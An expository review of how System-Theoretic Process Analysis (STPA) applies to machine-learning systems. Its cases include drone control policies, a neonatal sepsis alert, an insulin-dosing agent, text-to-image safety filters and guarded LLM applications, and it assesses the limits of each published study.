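Testers can find failures sooner by starting where failure is likely. Lin and colleagues began with the starting conditions that seemed hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting and moving, and spread the remaining tests evenly. This cut the average number of tests before the first failure to 63 for the pole and 525 for the walking robot. The contexts in a list of UCAs could suggest such conditions too. These guesses can be wrong, though. On the car task, the failures were not quite where Lin and colleagues expected,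 and their method needed 444 tests, while a competing method, which was guided by the reward, needed 96.

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say their method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario, perturbation tests may miss rare cases, and thorough testing takes a lot of computing power. Experts still have to choose the subtasks by hand, and the simulator may differ from the real world. The method also shows only which conditions and failures occur together, not why the network fails. A finding such as "the drone often crashes at 9 m/s" therefore explains less than a loss scenario in STPA normally should.

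They did infer two causes from the training: the policy had trained too little in wind, and its reward did too little to keep it away from obstacles. They added a training stage of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close. They left the results for a later paper, so there is no evidence yet that the cycle of analysis and retraining makes the drone safer. The changes could also cause new problems. A drone trained with a heavy penalty for closeness might not fly through a narrow gap and so never arrive (H-2).

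### Controllers that change during operation

*RL-STPA* analyses one fixed version of the policy at a time. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, considered systems that change their own configuration while running. They divided such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which monitors it and changes its settings. Each change is then a control action that can be unsafe. What the analyst has to examine depends on the kind of change:

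| Type | What the managing part does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing that affects safety | The monitoring interferes anyway, for example by using up processor time |
| I | Picks from configurations that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | It applies a configuration from outside that set |
| II | Picks from configurations that are safe only in certain conditions | It applies one when the conditions do not hold, perhaps because a reading arrived late |
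| III | Creates configurations during operation and checks them then | It also switches to a fail-safe configuration too late or not at all, or works with outdated or conflicting goals |

Diemert and Weber tried this on three systems. The simplest was a water heater that picks its control settings to suit the conditions (Type II). They found eight UCAs for it. In one, the monitor records a change in water flow too late, so the heater picks the wrong settings and overheats. They found 29 UCAs for a wireless sensor network and 45 for an underwater vehicle, both Type III systems.

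The drone's wind limit makes its policy a Type II configuration, which is safe only while a condition holds. If the policy kept learning in flight, it would be Type III, because nobody could check its future weights in advance. If the developers retrain the policy on the ground, the change happens outside the drone, and the control action to analyse is their decision to release the new version, as in DeepSTPA's development loops.

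Analysts can use Diemert and Weber's method to analyse all this before the system runs, but for Type III the safety of each new configuration still depends on checks made during operation. The method also assumes a particular architecture for the managing part. Diemert and Weber did not test whether different analysts would reach the same results, or whether analysts find more with the additions than with standard STPA.

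### What survives retraining

If the developers retrain the drone's policy, the losses, hazards and safety constraints stay the same because they come from the mission. The control structure also stays the same unless the new version has different sensors or authority. The unsafe control actions still apply if they describe commands and the state of the world. Almost everything Hobbs and colleagues wrote would still apply, since none of it refers to a particular set of weights.

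*RL-STPA* derives the subtasks partly from successful flights and allows analysts to group states by activity inside the network. A retrained policy might fly differently or have different internal patterns, so the analyst would have to check that the subtasks still make sense.

Test results for one version of the policy do not carry over to the next, but its failures are a good place to start testing. Lin and colleagues trained agents on three of their tasks with several algorithms and found clusters of failures in similar places whichever algorithm they used. Developers should therefore give every new version the tests that the last one failed. Those tests aren't enough on their own, because Lin and colleagues also found scattered failures outside the expected regions. Developers who add the tested wind speeds to the training also need new tests, since success at 9 and 18 m/s would then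 reveal little about gusts or speeds in between.

Failures recorded during a policy's training go out of date in the same way. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for finding failures in trained agents, therefore reruns each test on the final agent and counts only new failures. The drone's 4.5 m/s limit also applies only to the version that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested, so the developers would have to measure it again before each release.

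## A sepsis alert and an insulin pump

*RL-STPA* adapted STPA to one kind of controller. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024, since revised) asked more broadly whether an analyst can follow the ordinary steps of STPA for very different machine learning systems, and what has to change. They analysed a linear model that warns of sepsis in preterm infants, a reinforcement learning agent that doses insulin, and a text-to-image model that artists use for storyboards. They then wrote a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), for practitioners with no training in system safety.

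One lead analyst analyzed all three cases. For the sepsis model, the analyst had a preliminary meeting with the developers and otherwise relied mainly on their published article. For the insulin agent, the analyst met regularly during 2023 with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom was developing such dosing algorithms. The text-to-image case drew on interviews and a workshop. The analyst drew three system boundaries around each system, which gave nine control diagrams. For the sepsis model, for example, the boundaries were around data collection, model development and clinical use. The co-authors and outside experts commented on the results, but no second analyst repeated a case independently, so it is unclear how much the findings depend on the analyst.

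The sepsis model ran in the background at a Dutch hospital without doctors acting on it, and the insulin agent existed only in research. Because neither system was treating patients, there were no accidents to check the analysis against.

### What counts as a loss

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon distinguish three kinds of loss. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death and injury. Performance-related losses occur when the system works less well than people expect, loses someone money or damages their reputation. Sociotechnical losses are other harms to people and groups, such as lost privacy.

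| Kind of loss | Sepsis alert | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Death or injury of an infant | Death or injury of the patient |
| Performance-related | Wasted time; damage to the reputation of the physician in charge | Lower efficiency; wasted money |
| Sociotechnical | Loss of the patient's privacy | Lower quality of life, including less comfort and autonomy |

Standard STPA allows such a list, but a loss affects the rest of the analysis only if a hazard leads to it. The analysts wrote two hazards for the insulin pump in operation: the pump gives a larger dose than the patient needs, or a smaller one. They linked both hazards to all four losses, so the links don't distinguish the two.

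They then found 17 UCAs, nearly all about too much or too little insulin, and reported that none related directly to social or ethical risks. This follows from the choice of hazards. They listed autonomy among the losses, but neither hazard described a patient losing control of their own treatment. A third hazard, such as "the patient cannot stop or change a dose", would have brought autonomy into the analysis.

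### When an alert becomes an order

Late-onset sepsis is an infection that preterm infants pick up from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often detect it late. In *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression model on records of 292 infants with the infection and 1,497 without. Its inputs came from heart rate and blood oxygen readings taken every minute. The model adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and the system raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold.

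This learned component is much easier to inspect than the braking network or the drone's policy, because an engineer can read its weights and work out which inputs caused an alarm. Most of the difficulty is in how people use it.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew two versions of the control diagram for the hospital ward. In the first, physicians may ignore the alarm. The physician is at the top, orders blood tests, prescribes treatment, and receives the alarm as feedback. In the second, the hospital requires physicians to act on the alarm, so the alert system sits above the physician and the alarm is a control action. The model and its threshold are the same in both, so whether the alert system is a controller depends only on the hospital's rule.

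The rule also determines where a false alarm belongs in the analysis. If the alarm is feedback, a false alarm goes into a loss scenario as a possible cause of the physician's UCA of prescribing antibiotics to an infant without sepsis. If the alarm is a command, raising it falsely is itself a UCA, and the analyst has to ask whether anyone has the authority to refuse it.

Some American hospitals have used other sepsis alerts as commands. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describes a case in Nevada, where an alert flagged a patient who had just arrived in the emergency room. The hospital's protocol required the nurse, Adam Hart, to give a large dose of intravenous fluids immediately. Hart found that the patient was on dialysis, so the fluids could have overloaded their system. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. Hart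 refused, according to Scientific American, and the patient received a slow infusion instead after a physician intervened.

The order would have been dangerous even if the alert was right about sepsis. When an alarm triggers treatment, the analyst has to examine the command "give a large dose of fluids" in a context that includes the state of the patient's kidneys. An analyst who checked only the alarm's accuracy would miss this danger. The alert's role also depended on who received it, since the nurse had to follow it but a physician could overrule it.

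Even the people involved may disagree about which diagram is correct. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a nurse at the UC Davis hospital in California who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for the patient's leukaemia. The nurse drew blood anyway, because overriding the alert required a physician's approval and a mistaken override could lead to disciplinary action. The test came back negative. The hospital said it intended its algorithms as a starting point for clinical assessment. An analyst would draw the alert as feedback based on the hospital's description, but as a controller based on the nurse's account. The preterm model had no such users yet, so Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had to draw both possibilities.

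### Unsafe control actions in the sepsis case

Across their three cases, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found three kinds of UCA:

- **Functional:** a controller malfunctions. For example, the insulin pump does not release the insulin that the patient needs.
- **Poor design decisions or misuse:** the team that prepares the sepsis data includes variables that reveal a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.
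- **Poor communication or coordination:** the developers of the sepsis model settle its design without timely advice from clinicians.

In the design example, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and watches the infant more closely. If the model's input includes records of these actions, the model can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but it will then be useless for warning a doctor who suspects nothing.

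However, Van den Berg and colleagues already knew about this danger and had left such variables out. Their article was the lead analyst's main source. The example shows that STPA can represent the mistake, but not that using STPA would have revealed it if the developers had not found it.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon listed missing, false, late and excessive alarms for the alert itself. The table below gives a context for each, and adds an alarm that comes too early and one that stops too soon.

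| Type of UCA | Example for "raise a sepsis alarm" | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | The system does not raise an alarm when an infant has sepsis and nobody suspects it | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late |
| Giving the command leads to a hazard | The system raises an alarm when the infant does not have sepsis | The infant receives unnecessary antibiotics |
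| | The system raises an alarm when the infant does not have sepsis and staff have already answered many false alarms | Staff ignore a later alarm that is correct |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system raises an alarm hours after the infection has become detectable | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late |
| | The system raises an alarm before a blood test can confirm the infection | A negative test wrongly reassures the physician |
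| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The system cancels the alarm before a clinician has seen it | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late |

The early alarm is difficult to handle because the model is meant to give early warning, but the earlier it detects sepsis, the less likely a test is to confirm the alarm at the time. A safety constraint for the physician could require a second test some hours later.

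Rismani, Dobbe and Moon described the missing alarm as occurring "when risk is high". Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, the context should be the infant's actual condition, since "risk" might mean only the model's estimate. With the stricter wording, no threshold can prevent both UCAs, because an imperfect model will sometimes fail to raise an alarm for an infant with sepsis and sometimes raise one for an infant without it.

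### Choosing the alarm threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model screens 1,000 infants once each, and 50 of them have sepsis. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it raises an alarm for 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent for 855 of the 950 infants without sepsis and raises 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are for infants with sepsis.

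The hospital could move the threshold up or down:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 98% | 20 | 19 | 61% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 5 | 190 | 19% |

STPA lists missed cases and false alarms as unsafe at every one of these thresholds, but it does not choose between them. To do that, someone has to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If it is k times as bad, the total harm is

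harm = k × missed cases + false alarms

Lowering the threshold from high to middle prevents 10 missed cases and adds 76 false alarms, which is worthwhile if k is above 7.6. Lowering it from middle to low prevents 5 more missed cases and adds another 95 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if k is above 19. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three if a missed case is between 7.6 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An STPA doesn't supply a value for k, because its list of losses includes an infant's death, wasted time and damage to a physician's reputation but doesn't weight them against each other.

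Real conditions are harder than the example. Van den Berg and colleagues tested hourly predictions, which at 90% specificity would set off an average of 2.4 false alarms a day for each infant without sepsis. The real model is also less accurate than the invented one. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen infant with sepsis higher than one without. This was 73% for the real model at the moment when doctors first suspected sepsis, but would normally be at least 85% for a model with the example's sensitivity and specificity.

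Van den Berg and colleagues tested several thresholds by simulating the model's use over infants' whole hospital stays, with a limit of three alarms a day to avoid alarm fatigue. Within that limit, the model detected at least 47% of cases before doctors suspected anything. This directly answered the question that STPA leaves open, although the limit was itself a judgement about how many alarms staff would tolerate.

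STPA is more useful for finding risks that the simulation leaves out. Up to 53% of the infants with sepsis would get no early alarm, and their doctors would have to notice the infection without one, as they do now. In one of the PHASE study's loss scenarios, a physician sees no alert, assumes that the risk is low and acts later than they would have without the system. In that case, the alert could make care worse for the infants it misses. A simulation on old records can't show this, because the doctors in those records had no alert to rely on.

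An analyst can also treat setting the threshold as a control action. "The hospital keeps the same threshold after staff have begun to ignore alarms" is then a UCA, and it leads to the requirement that whoever sets the threshold must know how many alarms staff ignore and how many cases the model misses.

### Handing insulin doses to a learned agent

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin. Many measure their blood glucose and inject insulin themselves. Others have an artificial pancreas, in which a program uses readings from a glucose sensor to control a pump. Researchers hope reinforcement learning could adapt doses to each person, since clinical trials often leave out people with other illnesses and people from minority groups.

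A patient who injects insulin is a controller. In Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's operating diagram, the agent takes over this role and controls how much insulin the pump delivers and when. The patient receives the insulin, and the agent's only information about them comes from the glucose sensor. A patient who is about to eat or go for a run knows something that affects the right dose, but the diagram has no channel for passing it to the agent.

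The agent's role also depends on the system boundary. The agent is the controlled process while the developer designs and trains it, as in DeepSTPA's development loops. The diagram of patient care shows it only as part of the artificial pancreas, which a physician prescribes and a caregiver helps to manage. The analysts also classified the glucose sensor as a controller, with "monitor glucose level" as its control action. By the usual definition it is only a sensor, so its wrong readings belong in the loss scenarios for the agent's UCAs.

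Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that a reinforcement learning agent's process model is its map of the environment and its control algorithm is its reward model. This doesn't fit the research behind their case well. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) uses model-free algorithms, which learn what to do without building an explicit map of how the body responds. Once trained, the agent chooses doses without using the reward. Its control algorithm is the trained policy, and the closest thing to a process model that an analyst can inspect is the information the agent receives.

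That information matters because insulin starts to work after a delay and keeps working for some time. Two patients can have the same glucose reading when one of them still has a lot of active insulin from earlier doses. A further dose may be right for one and an overdose for the other. Basu and colleagues found that earlier researchers had mostly treated the current glucose reading as sufficient. They gave their agent an estimate of the insulin still active as well:

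eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the estimated effect of all earlier doses at time t, aₜ₋₁ is the last dose, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the effect fades. The value of λ differs between drugs and between people. For example, if λ is 0.8 and the agent gives 3 units three times in a row, the estimate rises from 3 to 5.4 and then to 7.3. Each dose might look reasonable for the glucose reading at the time, even though the three together are too much.

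An analyst can express this as the UCA "the agent gives more insulin when the active insulin is already enough to bring the patient's glucose down". The hazards in the PHASE study make it easier to overlook because they refer to the dose "at a given time". The hazard "the patient has more active insulin than they need" would describe a state of the system, as STPA requires, and would cover a series of doses. The study's separate analysis of the agent's design includes choosing the wrong inputs as a UCA, but only in general terms.

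The analysts listed seven loss scenarios for the pump in operation. Five concern the sensor or the pump and its parts, such as a damaged tube or a sensor that takes readings too often or too rarely. The other two are improper design and training of the algorithm, and improper design of the reward function. Both are more like headings than scenarios, because the analysts didn't specify what would be improper.

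An analyst could be more specific by examining the reward that Basu and colleagues used. The agent loses 100 points and the training episode ends if glucose falls below 70 mg/dL or rises above 200 mg/dL. The agent loses fewer points for letting glucose drift towards either limit and for giving large doses. Because the episode ends at these limits, the agent gets little or no practice at bringing glucose back within them. Real patients' glucose often exceeds 200 mg/dL after a meal, so one possible loss scenario is that the agent gives such a patient the wrong dose because it lacks that practice.

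Basu and colleagues tested their agent only in simulation, on a version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The simulator contains 30 virtual patients, and they trained the agent for one, chosen at random. The agent performed about as well as networks with a memory of past readings and doses, and needed much less time and computer memory. This result supports giving the agent an estimate of active insulin, but doesn't show how it would perform with a faulty sensor or an unexpected meal.

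Setting the reward also takes the same kind of judgement as setting the sepsis threshold. The penalty is 100 points whether glucose is too low or too high, though very low glucose can become an emergency within minutes. The extra penalty for large doses favours caution. Whether it does so enough is a medical question, and in the analysts' diagram of the design process the doctor's only role is to give the developer feedback.

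## The development of a text-to-image model

The third case in the PHASE study was the development of a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from a written description called a prompt. Filmmakers can use such a model to make storyboards, the sequences of sketches that show a client what a video will look like. None of the losses in this case is a death or an injury, and most of the analysis concerns the teams that build the product.

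The text-to-image case predates the PHASE guideline. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they manage social and ethical risks and whether safety engineering could help. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) then tried STPA on text-to-image development. The researchers interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or managed the release of such models, and held three 90-minute workshop sessions with 15 artists from six countries. The lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each of three STPA analyses, and the researchers describe these analyses as a proof of concept. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) reused the case for PHASE, with the same number of UCAs.

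### Boundaries around the work

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon chose not to put the system boundary around the model itself, because a boundary in STPA should enclose what somebody can control. Developers choose the training data, the architecture and the tests, but the people the researchers consulted said they had little control over what a model learns and could see little of it. For example, developers can remove every image labelled as violent and still not know whether the model has learned to depict violence from the remaining images.

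They therefore drew boundaries around stages of work: preparing the training data, building a product around the model, and using the product to make a video. They kept the last boundary narrow because people can use a text-to-image model for almost anything, and "use of the product" would be too vague for an analyst to identify which hazards anyone could prevent. When a filmmaker makes one video for a client, somebody can prevent a hazard by changing the prompt or deciding not to publish.

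Rismani, Shelby and colleagues also chose these stages because they could find the most public information about them. They found it hard to break the architecture of a generative model into parts that form a control structure. DeepSTPA had similar trouble with the layers of a much smaller network.

Neither boundary covers the original training run. The first ends when the dataset is ready for training, and the second begins when a team adapts an existing model for a product. The sepsis and insulin analyses each had a boundary for developing the model, so this omission comes from the choice of stages, not the method.

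### Who controls whom

| Stage | Controllers | Control actions analysed | Hazards | UCAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Responsible ML team, product team, automated data filter | Set requirements for filtering and for the dataset; design filters; choose their thresholds | The dataset contains poor-quality images and captions, contains harmful content, or lacks diversity | 22 |
| Building the product | Responsible ML team, product team, prompt filter, model, image filter | Design filters; set their thresholds; set the model's parameters and constraints | The product generates an image that does not match the prompt, no image, or an unsafe image | 16 |
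| Making a video | Client, filmmaker, viewer, model, finished video | Give requirements; write prompts; send a message | The filmmaker cannot make a video, or not one the client wants; the video spreads false and harmful information | 9 |

The responsible ML team sets ethical and legal requirements for the company's models. Feedback to the teams can include test results and user comments. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also describe the data stage in terms of individual roles, with a responsible AI analyst giving safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them on to the data scientists.

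The finished video is not a controller because it makes no decisions. It only carries the message that the filmmaker decides to send.

The position of the responsible ML team is a more serious problem. The analysts assumed that this team sets the requirements, and placed it above the product team. Yet in one of their loss scenarios, the responsible ML team has too many reviews to finish, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. If the product team can do that, the requirements are closer to advice, like a sepsis alert that physicians may ignore, and whoever may approve a launch without them has control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that control and feedback are a crude way to describe how people collaborate and influence each other.

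One of the UCAs is that the responsible ML team provides its filtering requirements too late. The analysts linked this UCA to all three hazards of the data stage, because a missing filter could affect the quality, harmfulness and diversity of the dataset. But its context is only "too late in the process", which does not specify how late is unsafe. "After the product team has started to train on the dataset" would give the company a deadline to enforce.

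### A badly set filter threshold

The product has two safety filters. One screens prompts before they reach the model, and the other screens the images it generates. Each is a classifier that blocks its input when a score passes a threshold, much as the sepsis model raises an alarm. Setting the threshold too high lets harmful material through, and setting it too low blocks legitimate work.

The best threshold for one filter depends on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt filter stops 90% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones, while the image filter stops 80% of harmful images and blocks 4% of harmless ones. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of harmful requests succeed, and 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8% of harmless ones fail. But if the image filter misses everything that the prompt filter misses, 10% of harmful requests succeed.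 This could easily happen if the developers built both filters to detect nudity and a user asks for a demeaning stereotype. A team that tests only its own filter can't tell which case applies.

An analyst could write the UCA in two forms:

- The team sets the prompt filter's threshold too high when some users request sexual images of real people.
- The team sets the threshold too low when artists describe harmless scenes in words that often occur in banned prompts.

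The study's loss scenarios include several reasons why a team would do this, and the table groups some of them by kind of cause. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon left safety requirements out of their guideline, so the last column shows what they might look like.

| Kind of cause | Loss scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate control algorithm | The responsible ML team reuses a threshold from another product because it lacks the time or knowledge to set a new one | Nobody may release a product with a threshold chosen for a different one |
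| Wrong process model | The filter's designers misjudge what users want to express, and block prompts common in marginalised communities | The team tests the filter on prompts written by intended users |
| Inadequate input from another controller | The product team does not explain who will use the product, so the responsible ML team falls back on generic guidelines | The product team describes the users before filter design begins |
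| Missing feedback | The product team does not see what the image filter detects | Both teams receive counts and samples of blocked images |

These scenarios are more useful than "improper design of the reward function" in the insulin case, because each identifies something a manager can change. But they have little to do with machine learning, and almost all of them would apply equally to a filter with a fixed list of banned words. STPA needed no adaptation here because the analysts examined the people who set the threshold. The scenarios do not explain why the classifier gives a particular prompt the wrong score.

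The PHASE guideline also leaves out half of STPA's fourth step. It covers the causes of UCAs but not why a safe command might not take effect. For example, the responsible ML team might choose a good threshold, but the product team might release the software with the old one. The omitted half can contain more scenarios than the half that is covered. Crombie (2025) analysed a language-processing system with 13 control structures and listed 69 scenarios that involved UCAs and 86 that did not. In 56 of those 86, the control action was not executed or was executed improperly.

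### Feedback that does not reach the dataset's creators

Model developers often train on a dataset that another group collected and processed at another time. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that feedback between the two groups is often missing, and they list this as a common cause of unsafe control actions (UCAs) across their cases.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues based the data stage on the published documentation for Parti, a text-to-image model from Google. Parti's developers removed captions that were not in English. The analysts noticed that such a filter might also remove English words that are new or used mainly by particular social groups. New words often come from marginalised communities, so the model could fail to interpret prompts from artists in those communities.

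Each team could do its own job well and still miss this problem. The people who run the filter see a dataset with no foreign-language captions, as intended. The people who train the model see good average results, because the missing words are rare. The filmmaker gets useless images for certain prompts and doesn't know why. To find the cause, someone has to compare the prompts that fail with the captions the filter removed, but no one in the control structure receives both. If the developers build the next dataset with the same filter, retraining the model won't fix the problem.

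Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that separate boundaries do not hide such problems, because shared control actions and feedback connect them. That is plausible for the first two stages, which involve the same two teams, but neither team is shown as a controller in the third stage, where the filmmaker appears. One UCA in that stage is that the filmmaker cannot provide prompts because the system blocks them. The cause is a decision by the responsible ML team or the product team, so the analyst has to find it in another diagram. A single diagram with the filmmaker at the bottom and both teams above would immediately show that the filmmaker has no channel for complaints.

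### When the model changes and its safeguards do not

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe one class of loss scenario as unique to AI. In these scenarios, developers retrain or update a model, or people start to use it for more purposes, and the existing safeguards no longer suit it even though nothing has broken.

For example, suppose a company tests its image filter on a model that draws blurred, generic faces. It then retrains the model on more data, and the new version can draw recognisable politicians. The filter has not changed, but nobody built it to detect fake photographs of real people. The corresponding UCA is "the product team releases a retrained model when nobody has tested the image filter on its images". Wider use can cause the same problem without retraining. A threshold that suits professional filmmakers may be far too permissive if the company later offers the product to schools.

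It is an exaggeration to call this class unique to AI. Leveson and Thomas already list an algorithm that becomes inadequate over time among the causes of UCAs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) repeats Leveson's more general point that controls often degrade, for instance when a controlled process changes and the people in charge don't update their understanding of it. The paper takes two remedies from system safety: regular audits and a formal review of every change.

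Learned components make such a review harder. Programmers who update ordinary software can usually list what they meant to change, and a reviewer can ask which safeguards depend on it. Developers who retrain a model on more data may not know which abilities it has gained and have to find them by testing. A review that starts from a list of intended changes would therefore miss the model's new ability to generate politicians' faces.

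The text-to-image case offers almost no evidence about this, because none of the scenarios in its summaries involves retraining. In the closest scenario, a team reuses an old threshold as the safeguard for a new product.

### The four claimed benefits

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon claim that PHASE helps analysts find hazards at the level of the whole system, take account of social harms, connect each harm to the people who can prevent it, and follow new hazards over time.

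The case best supports the claim about system-level hazards. An audit of the dataset or the model alone would not reveal that one team delivers its requirements too late for another to use them. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues also examined the same three stages with failure mode and effects analysis, in which the analyst asks how each part or step of a process could fail. Both methods found the filter that removes new English words, but STPA added UCAs about how the teams work together. The same lead analyst carried out both analyses, so one may have influenced the other.

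It is less clear how many of these findings would be new to a developer. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues considered some of them new because they had not seen them in the literature, but noted that companies usually keep such internal problems confidential. A product manager at one of those companies might already have known about the late requirements.

The analysts took social harm seriously in their list of losses, which consists of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They derived the list from what artists and developers said they valued. Standard STPA already allows such losses. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on the ethics of AI systems, gives fairness and reputation as examples of STPA losses.

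But the list leaves out some of the people with most to lose. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues describe artists' concerns that developers train models on their work and that the models threaten their livelihoods. The six losses don't include income or control over one's own work. They also don't include the privacy or dignity of a person depicted in a sexual image without consent, though the analysts mention such images as a possible result. The first boundary makes the omission worse because it starts after someone has obtained the source images, so the analysis doesn't cover whether the artists agreed. A written list does make omissions easy to see and challenge, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon could reply, but somebody still has to challenge it, and the PHASE version has the same six losses as the earlier one.

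The claim about accountability is less well supported. The PHASE study gives three answers to who is responsible for a bad filter threshold: the model developers in its main text, the product team in its summary of UCAs, and the responsible ML team in its loss scenarios. One scenario lists unclear ownership of the filter settings as a cause. A company could use STPA to settle who is responsible, since every UCA must name a controller, but the analysts did not do so here.

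The analysis also stops too low in the chain of responsibility. Many of the scenarios end with a team that had no time before the launch. Someone set the launch date and decided how many reviewers to hire, but none of the three diagrams includes an executive. Stopping at "the team was overloaded" leaves the underlying cause unaddressed, as stopping at the operator's mistake does in an accident investigation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) counts PHASE among recent applications of STPA to frontier AI, but Rismani, Dobbe and Moon say that their boundaries did not focus on governance inside or outside the company.

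Even the links between hazards and losses are not stable enough for a traceable chain. In 2023, the analysts linked harmful content in the dataset to accessibility, quality and reputation. The PHASE version links it to diversity, accessibility and reputation, without explaining the change. Either set is defensible, but a company that used these links to prioritize hazards could make different decisions about the same hazard depending on which version it used.

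The case cannot test the claim about hazards that emerge over time, because the analysts studied each stage once and did not return after a new version of a model. Their advice on when to repeat an analysis is a poor fit for retraining. They recommend an update especially when the control structure diagram changes, but retraining seldom changes it, as with the drone. They suggest recording changes in what the model has learned as changes in its process model, but developers can see little of what a model learns, which is why the analysts chose the boundaries they did.

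### Suppliers, developers and deployers

In the text-to-image case, one company could employ both teams. Often, though, one organisation assembles the images, another trains the model, and a third builds the product the filmmaker uses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon based their boundaries on this supply chain but analysed each stage separately.

Recent work has moved only partly towards a joint analysis. Crombie proposed more than 100 mitigations, some of which concern a company's processes for developing AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* covers only systems in operation, and leaves the other phases and the interactions between them to future work. It cites Elif Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (2025) as a demonstration that STPA applies to systems that include AI. *Beyond Alignment* draws lessons for AI development from safety-critical industries.

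To draw the whole chain as one structure, an analyst would have to decide which companies control which others. A developer who pays for data often controls the supplier, because it can specify what to collect and reject a bad delivery, and the supplier reports how it collected and filtered the images. Delivering a dataset is not in itself a control action, because it does not constrain what the model developer does. The developer also constrains the company that deploys the model, through terms of use and default filter settings. That company should report to the developer which prompts its filters block and what its users complain about.

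In this version of the diagram, the UCA about late requirements becomes "the developer gives the supplier its filtering requirements after the supplier has finished collecting data". The remedy is a contract clause instead of a meeting between two teams. If the developer downloads a free dataset, there is no contract, and the creators may not know that the developer exists. The developer cannot tell them what to collect, and can only filter the data itself or decide not to use it.

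## Applications built on large language models

A large language model is a network trained to continue text. A company that builds a product on another developer's model usually can't retrain it or see how it works inside. But the company can decide what information the model receives, which programs it can operate, and what checks its output has to pass. Two recent proposals use STPA to design these parts of the product.

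### Guards as controllers

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues that developers should carry out a hazard analysis for any product with a machine learning component. Its running example is an application that recommends trails. A bad recommendation can leave someone stranded on a mountain, even though the application's mistakes may seem minor compared with an insulin pump's.

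One way to apply STPA to an application built on a large language model is to treat the model as an unreliable component that needs controllers around it. The table applies STPA's terms to a trail recommender, with illustrative details.

| STPA term | In a trail recommender |
|---|---|
| Loss | A hiker is injured |
| Hazard | The application directs a hiker to a trail that is unsafe for them in current conditions |
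| Controlled process | The language model and the answers it produces |
| Controller | A validator, which is a program that checks each answer before the hiker receives it |
| Control actions | Pass, block or replace an answer |
| Process model | The validator's data on trails, weather and the hiker's experience |
| UCAs | The validator passes a route over a collapsed bridge; the validator blocks a correct answer that the hiker urgently needs |

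The design assumes that the model will sometimes recommend a collapsed bridge, so the analyst doesn't have to explain why it would, which is the hardest part of analysing a learned component. The loss scenarios concern the validator instead. For example, its trail data might be a week old, which an engineer can investigate in the ordinary way. Most of the work is then in designing the controllers, which includes deciding what they check, what information they need, and what happens when an answer fails.

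The last entry in the table, that output validation can suppress a correct answer, also appears in Hong, Timperley and Kästner's own mapping. Suppose a hiker asks for the quickest way down as a storm approaches, and the model correctly suggests a service road that is closed to the public. A validator that blocks every closed route would withhold this answer. The same block would not harm someone at home planning a walk, so the analyst has to specify in the UCA that the hiker is already on the mountain.

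Loosening the validator would let more bad routes through, but the developers can also change what the application does after the validator blocks a route. It could show the service road with a warning, or give the number of the mountain rescue service.

In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a physical safeguard with the same problem. A household robot is carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. An emergency stop prevents the collision but can spill the soup on the child, so the robot needs a limit on how hard it brakes.

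### Commands that nobody can list

An analyst could examine each of the train door controller's four commands, but a language model's output is free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of 20 tokens. Grouping similar outputs doesn't help much, because the same sentence can be safe or dangerous depending on the reader. For example, "You can stop taking the tablets now" could harm a reader, depending on which tablets they take.

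The tasks are open-ended too. As Chen and colleagues point out, traditional hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift" for a robot, but a robot that accepts any instruction in ordinary language has no such list.

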